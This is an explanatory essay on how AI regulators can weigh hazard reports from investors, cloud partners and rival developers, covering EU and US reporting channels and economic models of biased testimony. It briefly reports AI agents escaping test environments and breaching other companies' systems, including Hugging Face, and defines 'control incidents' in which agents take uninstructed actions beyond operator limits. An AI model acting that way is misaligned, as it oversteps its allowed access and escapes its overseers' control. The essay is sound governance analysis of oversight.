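# How regulators should weigh AI hazard reports from investors, cloud partners and rivals

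## Who reports AI hazards with money at stake, and to whom?

Governments that oversee artificial intelligence rarely see inside the companies that build it. They can demand documents and run tests, but they need a reason to look, which often comes from outside government. A developer or one of its employees may report a hazard. Warnings may also come from those with a good view of the system and a financial stake in the company behind it, such as investors, cloud providers, customers or competitors. Courts and financial regulators have long dealt with such witnesses, but the authorities that would hear their warnings about AI are new, and several took up the work only in 2026.

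A *hazard report* is a statement to a public authority that an AI system or developer has caused, or could cause, serious harm. Statutes use narrower categories (serious incidents, critical safety incidents or infringements), so a true and alarming report may fit none of them.

An *interested informant* is a person or company that gains or loses money depending on whether somebody makes a report, or on whether anyone believes it. A short seller (an investor who profits when a company's share price falls) can profit in the week the accusation spreads, whatever a regulator concludes a year later, but a company suing for damages needs the finding to hold up. Employees can also have money at stake, through shares or rewards, but whistleblower law already provides for them much more than for the others.

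Some of these informants have already helped expose AI hazards. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, traces how the public learned of the recent cases in which AI agents broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems. It lists independent researchers, AI firms, government evaluators and companies that the agents had breached as the sources, but no investors or cloud companies.

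### What each informant sees and wants

The entries below are inferences from each party's business position, and the financial incentives will vary from case to case. A *cloud partner* supplies computing or hosting to an AI developer, and often holds shares in it or resells its models. A *downstream provider* builds its own product on another company's model.

| Informant | What it can see | Gain from reporting | Gain from silence |
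|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | Accounts and managers' assurances; board papers, if the stake is large | Pressure to fix a fault before it costs more; cover if the truth comes out later | The shares keep their price |
| Short seller | Public filings, former staff, customers, its own tests of the product | The share price falls | Time to build the position cheaply; little after that |
| Cloud partner | Computing use, security alerts, traffic leaving its machines | Less blame for what ran on its machines; leverage in negotiations | Hosting and resale income; the value of its shares |
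| Downstream provider | How the model behaves in its own product; the documentation it did or did not get | Better information, a refund, somebody else to blame | Continued supply; no alarm among its own customers |
| Rival developer | Results from testing the model through public access; what new recruits know | Delay, cost or restrictions for a competitor | No new rules for the whole industry; no complaint in return |
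| Company harmed by another's AI | Its own logs and losses | Compensation, and an account that puts the fault elsewhere | No publicity for its own weak security; a quiet settlement |

A large shareholder that warns of a hazard stands to lose money if the share price falls, while a short seller stands to gain. For the leading AI labs this difference has been mostly theoretical, because private companies are hard to short, and a sceptic could at most bet against a lab's listed partners. That may change soon. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed in October for a public share offering.

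Cloud partners are the hardest to classify because one company can also be an investor and a rival. Google has invested in Anthropic, rents it computing power, and sells its own Gemini models against Claude. Such a company's incentive to report depends on how a report would affect all of these interests together. Suppose a cloud company owns $10 billion of a lab's shares, earns $2 billion a year from hosting it, and would gain $1 billion in sales of its own model if a regulator restricted the lab's. If a credible report would cut the value of the shares by a tenth and the hosting income by a quarter, the company would lose $1.5 billion by reporting and gain $1 billion, so it has a financial incentive to stay silent. If it first sells all but $2 billion of the shares, the loss falls to $0.7 billion and it has an incentive to report, even though the lab's safety hasn't changed. A regulator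 therefore needs to know the informant's financial position on the date of the report, not just whether it is an investor or a partner.

The harmed company tends to have the best evidence of the damage but the worst evidence of what caused it. Hugging Face, an AI startup, was in this position after OpenAI's agents compromised part of its infrastructure in July 2026. A victim's logs can show what an intruder accessed, but usually not what instructions the intruder had, and how the law classifies the incident may depend on those instructions.

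### Channels in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act offers the most formal routes for reporting hazards. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task. It began enforcing the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Article numbers here follow the text of the Act published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), which includes the amendments of July 2026.

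Article 89 gives downstream providers a right to complain to the AI Office about the company whose model they use. The complaint must give a point of contact for the model's provider, the relevant facts, the provisions at issue, and the reasons for thinking the provider broke them. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) adds that complainants must explain why they qualify, sign the form and identify themselves. It encourages but does not require supporting documents. The channel covers only Articles 53 to 55. Those articles include duties on documentation and copyright, which have little to do with hazards, but they also require providers of the most advanced models to evaluate and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

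The right may cover more companies than its name suggests. SpringLex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* reproduces the Act's definition, which includes any provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model. A rival developer could probably qualify by building one small product on its competitor's model.

A genuine customer has a commercial reason not to report its own supplier, the company whose reaction it has most to fear. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that such a complaint names the customer, in a file that the Commission keeps for ten years after closing it. The Commission promises confidential handling, but the supplier can still read the file when it exercises its rights of defence.

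Article 85 is broader, allowing any person or company with grounds to think that somebody has infringed the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The law firm Steptoe, in *What are the rights provided by the AI Act?*, reads the article as requiring no special interest or legal standing, so a short seller has the same right as an injured user. The authority must take the complaint into account. Some complaints go to the AI Office instead, mainly those about systems whose maker also built the underlying model and those about AI inside very large online platforms. The Office may use its investigative powers in response to these complaints, even before it opens a formal investigation. In its *AI Act Complaint Tool*, the European Commission asks complainants for their identity, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed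 description of the alleged infringement.

That tool excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which include the duties that bear most directly on catastrophic hazards. A fund with good evidence that a lab skipped a required evaluation of a dangerous capability therefore can't use it. The fund also has no right to complain under Article 89, because it isn't a downstream provider. It can write a letter, which the AI Office is free to act on, but it has no complaint channel of its own. A cloud partner is in the same position unless it also builds products on the model.

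An outsider might instead try the scientific panel, a body of 60 experts who must be independent of AI providers and must publish their interests. Under Article 90, only the panel can issue a "qualified alert" to the AI Office. It may do so if it has grounds to suspect that a model creates a specific danger on an EU-wide scale, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for classification as one with systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and reasons. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model. Article 90 doesn't bar the experts from using information sent by an interested party, but they would have to find it persuasive enough to include in their own alert.

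Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as certain AI used in medical devices or policing, to report serious incidents. According to DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days for critical infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. Outsiders have no formal role in this process, although a customer or victim who writes to the provider about an incident makes it aware and so in effect starts the reporting period. The exception is trials in real-world conditions, which the authority may suspend after any third party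 informs it of a serious incident.

Article 73 probably has little to apply to yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) notes that the most advanced general-purpose models fall under a separate reporting duty. Those reports go to the AI Office.

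The rules on protection from retaliation differ from those on the right to complain. Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's general whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), to reports of AI Act breaches. A "reporting person" is a human being who learned of the breach through work. This includes shareholders, board members, the self-employed, and people working under contractors and suppliers, as well as employees. An engineer at a cloud partner who notices something wrong at the lab should therefore qualify, as should a director whom an investor has placed on the lab's board.

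A company cannot be a reporting person, but the Directive extends its safeguards, "where relevant", to legal entities that the reporting person owns, works for or has a work-related connection with. The cloud engineer's employer may therefore be protected if the engineer reports. Under this wording, it has a much weaker claim to protection if it files a complaint in its own name and no individual reports. A short seller's analyst is a doubtful case, because the Directive requires a breach at an organisation with which the person had contact through work, in a setting where retaliation was possible. An analyst who only bought and tested the product may not meet either condition.

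People who report are protected if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true at the time and use an accepted channel. Motive is not a condition, so a shareholder who reports purely to save money has the same protection as one who reports from conscience.

People with a professional connection to a provider may also report anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* and answer follow-up questions through its secure inbox. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that the Directive's legal protection did not automatically cover reports of AI Act infringements until 2 August 2026, so early users had to rely on confidentiality.

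### Channels in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the nearest American equivalent. It requires developers of the most capable ("frontier") models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days to do so, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

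The law also lets any member of the public use the reporting mechanism, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters, and that presumably includes investors, rivals and suppliers. A report must include the date, the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident, a plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model, which an outsider will often struggle to establish.

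In the statutory text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the Office "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review those from the public. An informant with money at stake can therefore submit a report in California but has no right to have it read. The threshold is also high, since state officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet it, according to GovAI. Reports are exempt from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) adds that the state will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions, and that from 2027 the Office will produce a report on the incidents it hears of from developers and the public. A short seller who wants the market to hear an accusation will have to publish it separately.

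SB 53's whistleblower protections cover developers' employees. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* observes that even evaluation providers, the outside firms that test models, are not protected from retaliation for making a report or taking part in a government investigation. Investors and cloud partners are even further outside the law's protections. The Institute also notes the law's high threshold for a "catastrophic risk", which is fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

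New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. At signing, it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The duty to report falls on developers, and investors and suppliers should not assume that the Act gives them a reporting channel or any protection. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) responded to the state's new regulation by calling for independent incident reporting.

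The federal government is still developing a process, which has no statute behind it. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no federal law specifically for companies developing highly capable AI, and no general duty on them to disclose dangerous model behaviour. Ordinary securities rules do require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. Anthropic would be subject to that rule once listed.

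In October 2026 President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is designing a system for labs to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, where it discussed no new laws or rules. Its 120-day window therefore ends in mid-February 2027. The force calls disclosure mandatory, but its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Axios reporting cited in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

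So far the process includes labs but has no announced role for anyone reporting on them. Trump promised that the force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That outreach could become a channel for outsiders, but it gives them no right to report and no protection.

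Three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, have also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer describes their central category, the "control incident", as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits its operator had set. The category excludes events in which an outside attacker directed the agent. The practices ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did and analyse the root cause. They also create channels for reporting incidents and near-misses to the agencies. An outsider with money at stake could rarely supply this evidence and analysis. A breached company can prove that an agent entered its systems, but the developer holds the logs needed to establish who instructed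 it.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It does not appear to have become law, and Merken and Scarcella's finding implies that it was still a bill in September 2026. As introduced, it would add federal protection for current and former employees and independent contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. It would not protect a fund, a cloud company or a rival developer reporting in its own name.

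## When can a regulator learn from someone who wants a particular answer?

An informant with a stake in the regulator's decision may have reason to make the same accusation whether or not it is true, so the regulator learns less from hearing it. How much less depends on how often the informant would raise a false alarm and whether the regulator can check the information it provides. Economists worked out most of the theory in the early 1980s, often using salesmen as an example.

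### How far a motive weakens a report

A regulator needs two numbers. The *base rate* is the share of comparable allegations that prove true, before the regulator considers this informant's report. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a report or piece of evidence is if the hazard is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule combines them, most simply in terms of odds (the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false):

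odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the base rate of real hazards is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. An informant with little at stake reports 80% of real hazards and 20% of unreal ones. Its likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so its report moves the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. A rival developer also reports 80% of real hazards, but it reports 60% of unreal ones because even a false alarm would slow its competitor. Its ratio is 80/60, or about 1.33, so its report raises the probability to only about 7%.

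The rival then hands over log files of a kind found in 90% of cases where the hazard is real and 2% of cases where it is not. Such logs are 45 times as likely if the hazard is real, so they raise the probability that the rival is right to about 76%.

| What the regulator has | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the hazard is real |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the base rate | – | 5% |
| The rival's word | 1.33 | 7% |
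| The word of the informant with little at stake | 4 | 17% |
| The logs alone | 45 | 70% |
| The rival's word and the logs | 60 | 76% |
| The other informant's word and the logs | 180 | 90% |

The logs multiply the odds by 45 no matter who supplies them. The rival's motive lowers the weight of its assertion, but not the weight of evidence the regulator can check. A regulator that threw out the whole file because a competitor sent it would treat the claim as 5% likely when the file makes it 76% likely.

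This assumes the logs are genuine. If the rival would forge such logs in one out of ten cases where the hazard isn't real, they would turn up in about 12% of those cases instead of 2%, and the probability that the hazard is real would drop from 76% to about 35%. Until somebody authenticates the evidence, the informant's motive still affects its weight.

Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that, if the hazard is real, the logs are equally likely to look as they do whether or not the rival reports, and that the same holds if the hazard is not real. That would be false if the rival reported only because it had seen the logs. The report would then add no evidence, and the right figure would be the 70% that the logs support alone.

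An informant at the other extreme would complain whatever the truth. The complaint's likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so it should not change the regulator's beliefs. The economist Paul Milgrom calls such a signal neutral in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

AI regulators can't yet look up these reporting rates, because most of their complaint channels are only months old. The rates would also change with the regulator's behaviour. If an agency began to restrict developers based on a rival's complaints, the rival would gain more from each false alarm, so it would raise more of them. As its false-alarm rate rose from 60% towards 80%, the ratio would fall towards 1. A discount estimated from past complaints may therefore be too small once regulators start acting on complaints.

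### Claims that nobody can check

A claim is *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. A rival's remark that a competitor's managers don't take safety seriously would usually qualify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who wants a receiver to make a somewhat different decision from the one the receiver would make with full knowledge. In the model, the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected part of the proof, but the theorem still holds.

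Wolitzky (2024) works through the simplest version in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, restated here for a regulator and a rival developer. A hazard's severity is a number *s*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 (harmless) and 1 (catastrophic). The rival knows *s*, but the regulator doesn't. The regulator must choose how strictly to act, a number *a* on the same scale. It wants *a* to equal *s*, so its loss is (*s* − *a*)². The rival wants *a* to equal *s* + *b*, so its loss is (*s* + *b* − *a*)². The bias *b* is how much stricter the rival wants the regulator to be than the facts justify.

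A rival with a bias of 0.1 wants the regulator to believe that a hazard is 0.1 more severe than the rival thinks it is. If the regulator believed exact figures, a rival that saw a severity of 0.5 would claim 0.6. If the regulator expected this and subtracted 0.1, the rival would claim 0.7 instead. The same problem arises with any bias, however small, so no exact figure is credible.

A vaguer message can be. Suppose the rival says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at *c*. After "low" the regulator does best to act at the middle of the lower range, *c*/2, and after "high" at the middle of the upper one, (1 + *c*)/2. The rival will use the words honestly if it is indifferent between them when the severity is exactly *c*. That happens when the strictness it wants there, *c* + *b*, lies halfway between the two responses:

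*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = 0.5 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the line falls at 0.3, and the regulator sets strictness at either 0.15 or 0.65. A rival that sees a severity of 0.2 wants a strictness of 0.3. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the rival has no reason to exaggerate.

This rival can credibly send at most two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Wolitzky's equations imply that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the rival's bias, which is 0.4 here. Three ranges would need lengths of more than 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which do not fit on a scale of length 1. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the dividing line falls to zero or below, so even two messages are impossible and the regulator learns nothing from what the rival says.

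The two messages cut the regulator's average squared error by 63% compared with no information. At a bias of 0.2, the line between them is at 0.1 and the reduction is only 27%. The rival's lack of credibility hurts the rival too, because in this model both sides do better when more information gets through. An honest rival therefore has its own reason to look for evidence or for a costly signal, which is an act that would hurt a false reporter more than a truthful one.

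The ranges are also unequal, so a regulator learns more when a company says something that goes against its own interest. A rival that says "low" narrows the severity to a range of 0.3, while "high" leaves a range of 0.7. A developer that wants leniency, with a bias of the same size, switches from "this is minor" to "this is serious" at 0.7, so "serious" narrows the severity to a range of 0.3 and "minor" leaves a range of 0.7.

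None of this information is guaranteed. Wolitzky points out that every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores all messages, so the sender has no reason to make them informative. An agency known to discard rivals' complaints unread would tend to receive uninformative ones.

Whether a rival AI developer's bias is closer to 0.1 or to 0.25 depends partly on the remedy. If the regulator can only restrict the accused company, the rival may want the harshest action however severe the hazard is. Wolitzky gives the example of a sender that always prefers one action to the other, whatever the facts, as a case in which no talk is informative. If the likely response is a new test that every developer must run, exaggerating the hazard also burdens the rival, so its bias is smaller.

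Even a rival that always wants the harshest action might tell the regulator something useful about where to look. Wolitzky describes a result of Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods, the buyer will take at most one, and the seller only wants to make a sale. The seller has no reason to lie about which good is better, and in their example this advice raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a rival that would welcome any investigation might truthfully say that a model's safeguards are weaker against cyberattacks than against misuse in biology.

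Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because even a slight preference by the sender for one answer could determine what it says. This objection is fairly strong for AI companies. For example, a rival that sells cybersecurity tools would rather have the regulator investigate its competitor's cyber safeguards, even if the competitor's other safeguards are weaker.

A regulator's own tests may make an informant's reports less informative. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) gave the receiver an imperfect signal of its own and found that the sender's messages could become less informative. One plausible reason is that a sender risks less by exaggerating when it expects other evidence to moderate the decision.

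### Evidence that a company can withhold but not forge

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on direct communication into two traditions, cheap talk and *verifiable disclosure*. In verifiable disclosure, the receiver can check the evidence, and the sender can withhold it but cannot forge it. The theory of verifiable disclosure is much more optimistic, at least at first.

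Milgrom's 1981 article contains the classic model. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can reveal or conceal each one, but cannot misstate any. The buyer knows this and that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible. Milgrom proves that in every reasonable equilibrium the salesman reveals everything that matters to the buyer's decision. He credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument, which economists call *unravelling*.

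Suppose every AI developer has run a standard safety evaluation, with grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), all equally common. The regulator can verify any grade a developer shows it, and treats each developer according to the grade it expects. If nobody disclosed, the regulator would assume the average, 3, so developers with a 4 or a 5 would gain by showing their results. Once they do, silence implies a grade of 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so developers with a 3 disclose as well. The average among those still silent falls to 1.5, and developers with a 2 disclose too. Only developers with a 1 then have nothing to gain by disclosing, so the regulator can correctly infer that a silent developer has a 1.

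In the general proof, a developer can always disclose everything, so it will never accept worse treatment than the truth warrants. The regulator's beliefs are right on average, so developers as a group can't get better treatment than the truth warrants. Since none does worse and the average is no better, each must get exactly what the truth warrants.

A rival, by contrast, wants to show bad results. If the regulator knows that a rival has tested a competitor's model and the rival reports nothing, the results were probably good.

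Milgrom acknowledges that his argument depends on the buyer being able to verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", and so to tell when the salesman is holding something back. He suggests that a better model would make the amount of data uncertain, but does not build one.

In the grades example, suppose only half of developers have run the evaluation, and the others can't prove that they haven't. If a developer with a 1 or a 2 stays silent, the regulator can't distinguish it from those with no results. Out of ten developers, five have no grade and would average 3 if tested, and two have grades of 1 or 2. The average among these seven is about 2.6, so developers with a 1 or a 2 gain by staying silent, while those with a 3 or better still disclose. Unravelling stops partway, and the regulator overestimates the safety of the worst models by more than one and a half grades.

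A regulator often doesn't even know which facts about an AI system are relevant. Dziuda's *Strategic Argumentation* considers advisers who can't lie but choose which arguments to present. In one example, a patient doesn't know which factors bear on the choice of a treatment and learns of them only from the doctor. A regulator assessing a new model can be in the same position. If it has never thought of a capability, it can't infer anything from the absence of a test for it.

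A rival's evidence raises a different problem, because the regulator seldom knows how many tests the rival ran. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of observations, and the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer corrects for this by assuming that every observation left out is no better than the weakest one shown, which requires knowing how many were left out.

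Logs like the rival's turn up in 2% of cases where there is no hazard. But if the rival ran 20 separate batches of tests and sent only the most alarming, the chance of finding at least one such batch when there is no hazard is about 33%. If the hazard is real, the rival would almost certainly find one. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 45 to about 3, and the rival's word and logs together support a probability of 17% instead of 76%, even though the logs are genuine. This is no better than the word alone of the informant with little at stake. A regulator should therefore ask a rival for its complete test record, including the runs that found nothing, or repeat the tests itself.

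Companies can also avoid having unfavorable evidence to disclose. Pei's *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015) changes the Crawford and Sobel model so that the sender must first decide what to find out, which usually takes money or effort. A sender that would withhold a finding may then choose not to look for it. A developer that expects a dangerous-capability test to go badly therefore has a reason to skip it, and can then truthfully say that it knows of no problem.

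For that reason, a duty to test can be more useful to a regulator than a duty to disclose. If the law requires a particular evaluation, the regulator knows that a result should exist, and the developer has to produce it or admit to breaking the rule. The EU's AI Act comes close to this by requiring evaluations of the most advanced models. Unravelling should work best for these required tests and worst for whatever else a developer has noticed about its model.

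### When the developer and its rival both give evidence

Courts in many countries rely on opposed parties to bring out the facts, and a regulator could do the same with a developer and its rival. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when competition between parties with verifiable information brings out everything relevant. They found that it depends on what the decision-maker already knows and how far the parties' interests conflict.

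A decision-maker may not need competition between interested parties if it reasons strategically and is well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. The regulator in the first grades example meets these conditions. It knows that the evaluation exists and that the developer wants leniency, so it can interpret the developer's silence without a rival's help.

Competition can replace some or all of this knowledge when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. For example, a naive regulator might take each document at face value and draw no conclusion from what is missing, in a case where the facts justify restricting one feature of a model. If the regulator is about to allow unrestricted release, the rival stands to lose and will produce the evidence of the hazard. If it is about to ban the whole model, the developer stands to lose and will produce the evidence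 that the hazard is confined to one feature.

Without such opposed interests, competition is generally not enough for a naive or poorly informed decision-maker. Milgrom and Roberts allow one other exception, for a decision-maker trying to advance the parties' own welfare, but an AI regulator's main job is to protect the public.

The encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom* gives three conditions for litigation to lead even a naive judge to the truth. The two sides must be equally informed, both must have access to verifiable evidence that demonstrates the truth, and one must prefer the decision the judge would reach with full information. A developer and its rival often fail to meet these conditions.

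A developer and its rival are rarely equally informed. The rival can test what the developer sells, but only the developer sees its internal models, its training records and most of its security logs. If the hazard is a flaw in a public chatbot, the rival may have evidence as good as the developer's, and even an inexperienced regulator could learn a good deal from an exchange between them. But when a hazard arises inside the laboratory, the rival has only suspicions and perhaps a former employee's recollections. The regulator is then relying on one interested party and needs enough experience of its own to judge that party's claims.

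Some reports are also harder to verify than others. The regulator can rerun a rival's prompts, but AI models often give different answers to the same prompt, and the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model by the time the complaint arrives. A fair check needs the same version and enough repetitions to estimate how often the failure occurs. Usually only the developer can supply an old version, so the accused company controls part of the evidence against it. The regulator can partly avoid this problem by asking the developer to preserve the version as soon as a complaint arrives.

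The two companies' interests conflict less than their competition suggests. They disagree about a restriction that would bind only one of them, but both may well prefer to keep quiet about a hazard they share, such as a jailbreak that works on every leading model, because disclosing it could bring expensive new rules for the whole industry. In that case, neither company wants the decision that a fully informed regulator would make, so neither has a reason to correct a regulator that is about to do nothing. Competition is therefore least likely to reveal hazards that all the leading models share, which are among those a regulator most needs to know about.

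The regulator may also be wrong about what each party wants. A developer under investigation clearly wants leniency, but its rival may also be its investor or cloud host, with a net interest that changes when it sells shares. A regulator that mistakes the direction of a party's bias will misread its silence and give too much weight to the wrong admissions.

Turning to outside experts may not be safer, because their interests can be harder to see than those of a declared rival. Thordal-Le Quement, in *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, studies a receiver who consults experts one after another without knowing which are honest and which want to push the decision upwards. After an extreme message, the receiver asks for a second opinion. A biased expert can try to prevent this by giving a slightly milder answer that an honest expert might give. Messages must become vaguer to remove that temptation,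 so the honest experts convey less.

The receiver, who consults the experts, can end up worse off when there are more experts to choose from, when consultations are cheaper, or even when experts are more trustworthy on average. This happens because an expert hopes to end the inquiry early. In a simple example with three possible states of the world, when the share of honest experts is high enough, the receiver learns more by committing to a single consultation than by keeping the option of a second. A regulator that hires evaluators to settle a dispute between a developer and its rival can remove that hope by deciding how many to consult before it hears from the first. It should also ask each evaluator who else pays them.

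## What makes a report costly to fake?

When a regulator can't check a claim, it can still look at what the informant risked by making it. The risk is informative only if a false reporter would have more to lose than a truthful one. The economist Michael Spence worked out this condition in the early 1970s while studying how employers can distinguish good job applicants from bad ones before hiring them.

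### Expense alone proves nothing

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined two groups of applicants, one whose work is worth 1 to the employer and one whose work is worth 2. The employer can't see which group an applicant belongs to, but it can see how much education they have. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example. Each unit of education costs the less productive group 1, in money and effort, and the more productive group half as much.

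Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching that level raises an applicant's wage by 1. The education costs a less productive applicant *y*, so it isn't worthwhile if *y* is above 1. It costs a more productive applicant *y*/2, so it is worthwhile if *y* is below 2. If *y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants meet the requirement, and the employer judges everyone correctly.

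If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Raising the cost for both wouldn't help, because everyone would get the education at a cost of 0.5 and nobody would at 1.5.

A signal's honesty depends on the trade-off the sender would face if it exaggerated, rather than on the cost of producing the signal. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, showed mathematically that an honest signal can cost nothing, or even benefit the sender. Biologists long accepted the "handicap principle", which holds that animals' signals are honest because they are costly to produce. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, explain why this is wrong and how it still became the leading theory.

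A fund that spends $2 million investigating an AI lab shows only that it expected to earn more than $2 million. It might have spent as much building a persuasive false case.

Spence's example also shows the harm in demanding too much. Raising the education requirement from 1.2 to 1.8 leaves the more productive applicants worse off and doesn't improve the employer's judgement. Similarly, when a regulator demands more sacrifice than it needs, truthful reporters bear the excess.

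### The decision to file

An informant that cares only about money will file a report if

*G* + *pR* − (1 − *p*)*S* − *c* > 0

Here *G* is the informant's commercial gain from filing, whether or not the regulator upholds the report. The chance that the regulator upholds it is *p*, the reward if it does is *R*, the penalty if it doesn't is *S*, and the cost of filing is *c*.

In a hypothetical case, the reward is $3 million, the penalty is $0.5 million and filing a report costs $0.1 million. The regulator upholds 60% of true reports and 5% of false ones.

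| $ million | True report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | +1.8 | +0.15 |
| Expected penalty | −0.2 | −0.475 |
| Filing cost | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| **Total with no commercial gain** | **+1.5** | **−0.425** |
| **Total with a commercial gain of 2** | **+3.5** | **+1.575** |

When informants have nothing to gain commercially, only those with true reports file. They expect to profit by $1.5 million, so filing can be informative even when it is profitable. A rival developer that would gain $2 million from a competitor's trouble files whether its report is true or false. To deter its false reports, the penalty has to exceed about $2.2 million. The rival would still file true reports until the penalty reached about $9.3 million.

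Abolishing the reward would barely affect the rival making a false report, who is the least credible informant and whose expected profit would fall from $1.575 million to $1.425 million. But the regulator would lose its most credible informant, because a truthful informant with no commercial gain would expect to lose $0.3 million and would stay silent.

Reducing the rival's commercial gain from a false report works better. A regulator could keep complaints confidential and impose no restrictions until it has checked them, so that a false alarm does less damage to the accused company. If the rival's gain fell below $0.425 million, the original $0.5 million penalty would be enough to deter a false report.

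With no reward and no penalty, the condition reduces to *G* > *c*. Because *p* has dropped out, the truth of the report no longer affects the decision. A rival would file whenever its gain exceeded the cost of the paperwork, so filing would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Rewards, penalties and accuracy

Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2021), in *Whistleblower rewards, false reports, and corporate fraud*, study a similar decision in a model where *p* depends on how courts work. A firm decides whether to break the law, an employee sees what it did and decides whether to file, and a court then decides the case, sometimes wrongly. The employee receives *R* if the court convicts the firm and pays *S* if it acquits. With no other gains or costs, the employee files if

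*p*/(1 − *p*) > *S*/*R*

Filing a report is worthwhile only if the odds of winning exceed the ratio of the penalty to the reward. A true report has better odds than a false one, so the ratio should lie between those odds. If it is too low, employees accuse innocent firms as well as guilty ones. If it is too high, nobody files and firms break the law freely. The 2017 working paper shows that setting the penalty equal to the reward (*R* = *S*) is enough if the court decides more than half of each kind of case correctly, since a true report then has better than even odds and a false one has worse.

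Reporting usually costs employees something that the law can't fully prevent, such as a promotion. If retaliation costs them *P*, the corresponding rule is *R* = *S* + 2*P*. A rival developer is in the opposite position, because it gains from reporting. Replacing *P* with *c* − *G* in the same algebra gives

*S* = *R* + 2(*G* − *c*)

In the invented case, this penalty is $6.8 million, or $3.8 million with no reward. It is well above the $2.2 million minimum because it works whatever the exact error rates are, as long as each is below half. A penalty set for employees is therefore likely to be too small for competitors.

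Companies can pay larger fines than employees can. Buccirossi and colleagues argue that employees can't pay fines large enough to offset large rewards, so reward programs need criminal sanctions for fabrication. A cloud company could pay a fine of several million dollars, but a fund might file its report through a shell company with few assets.

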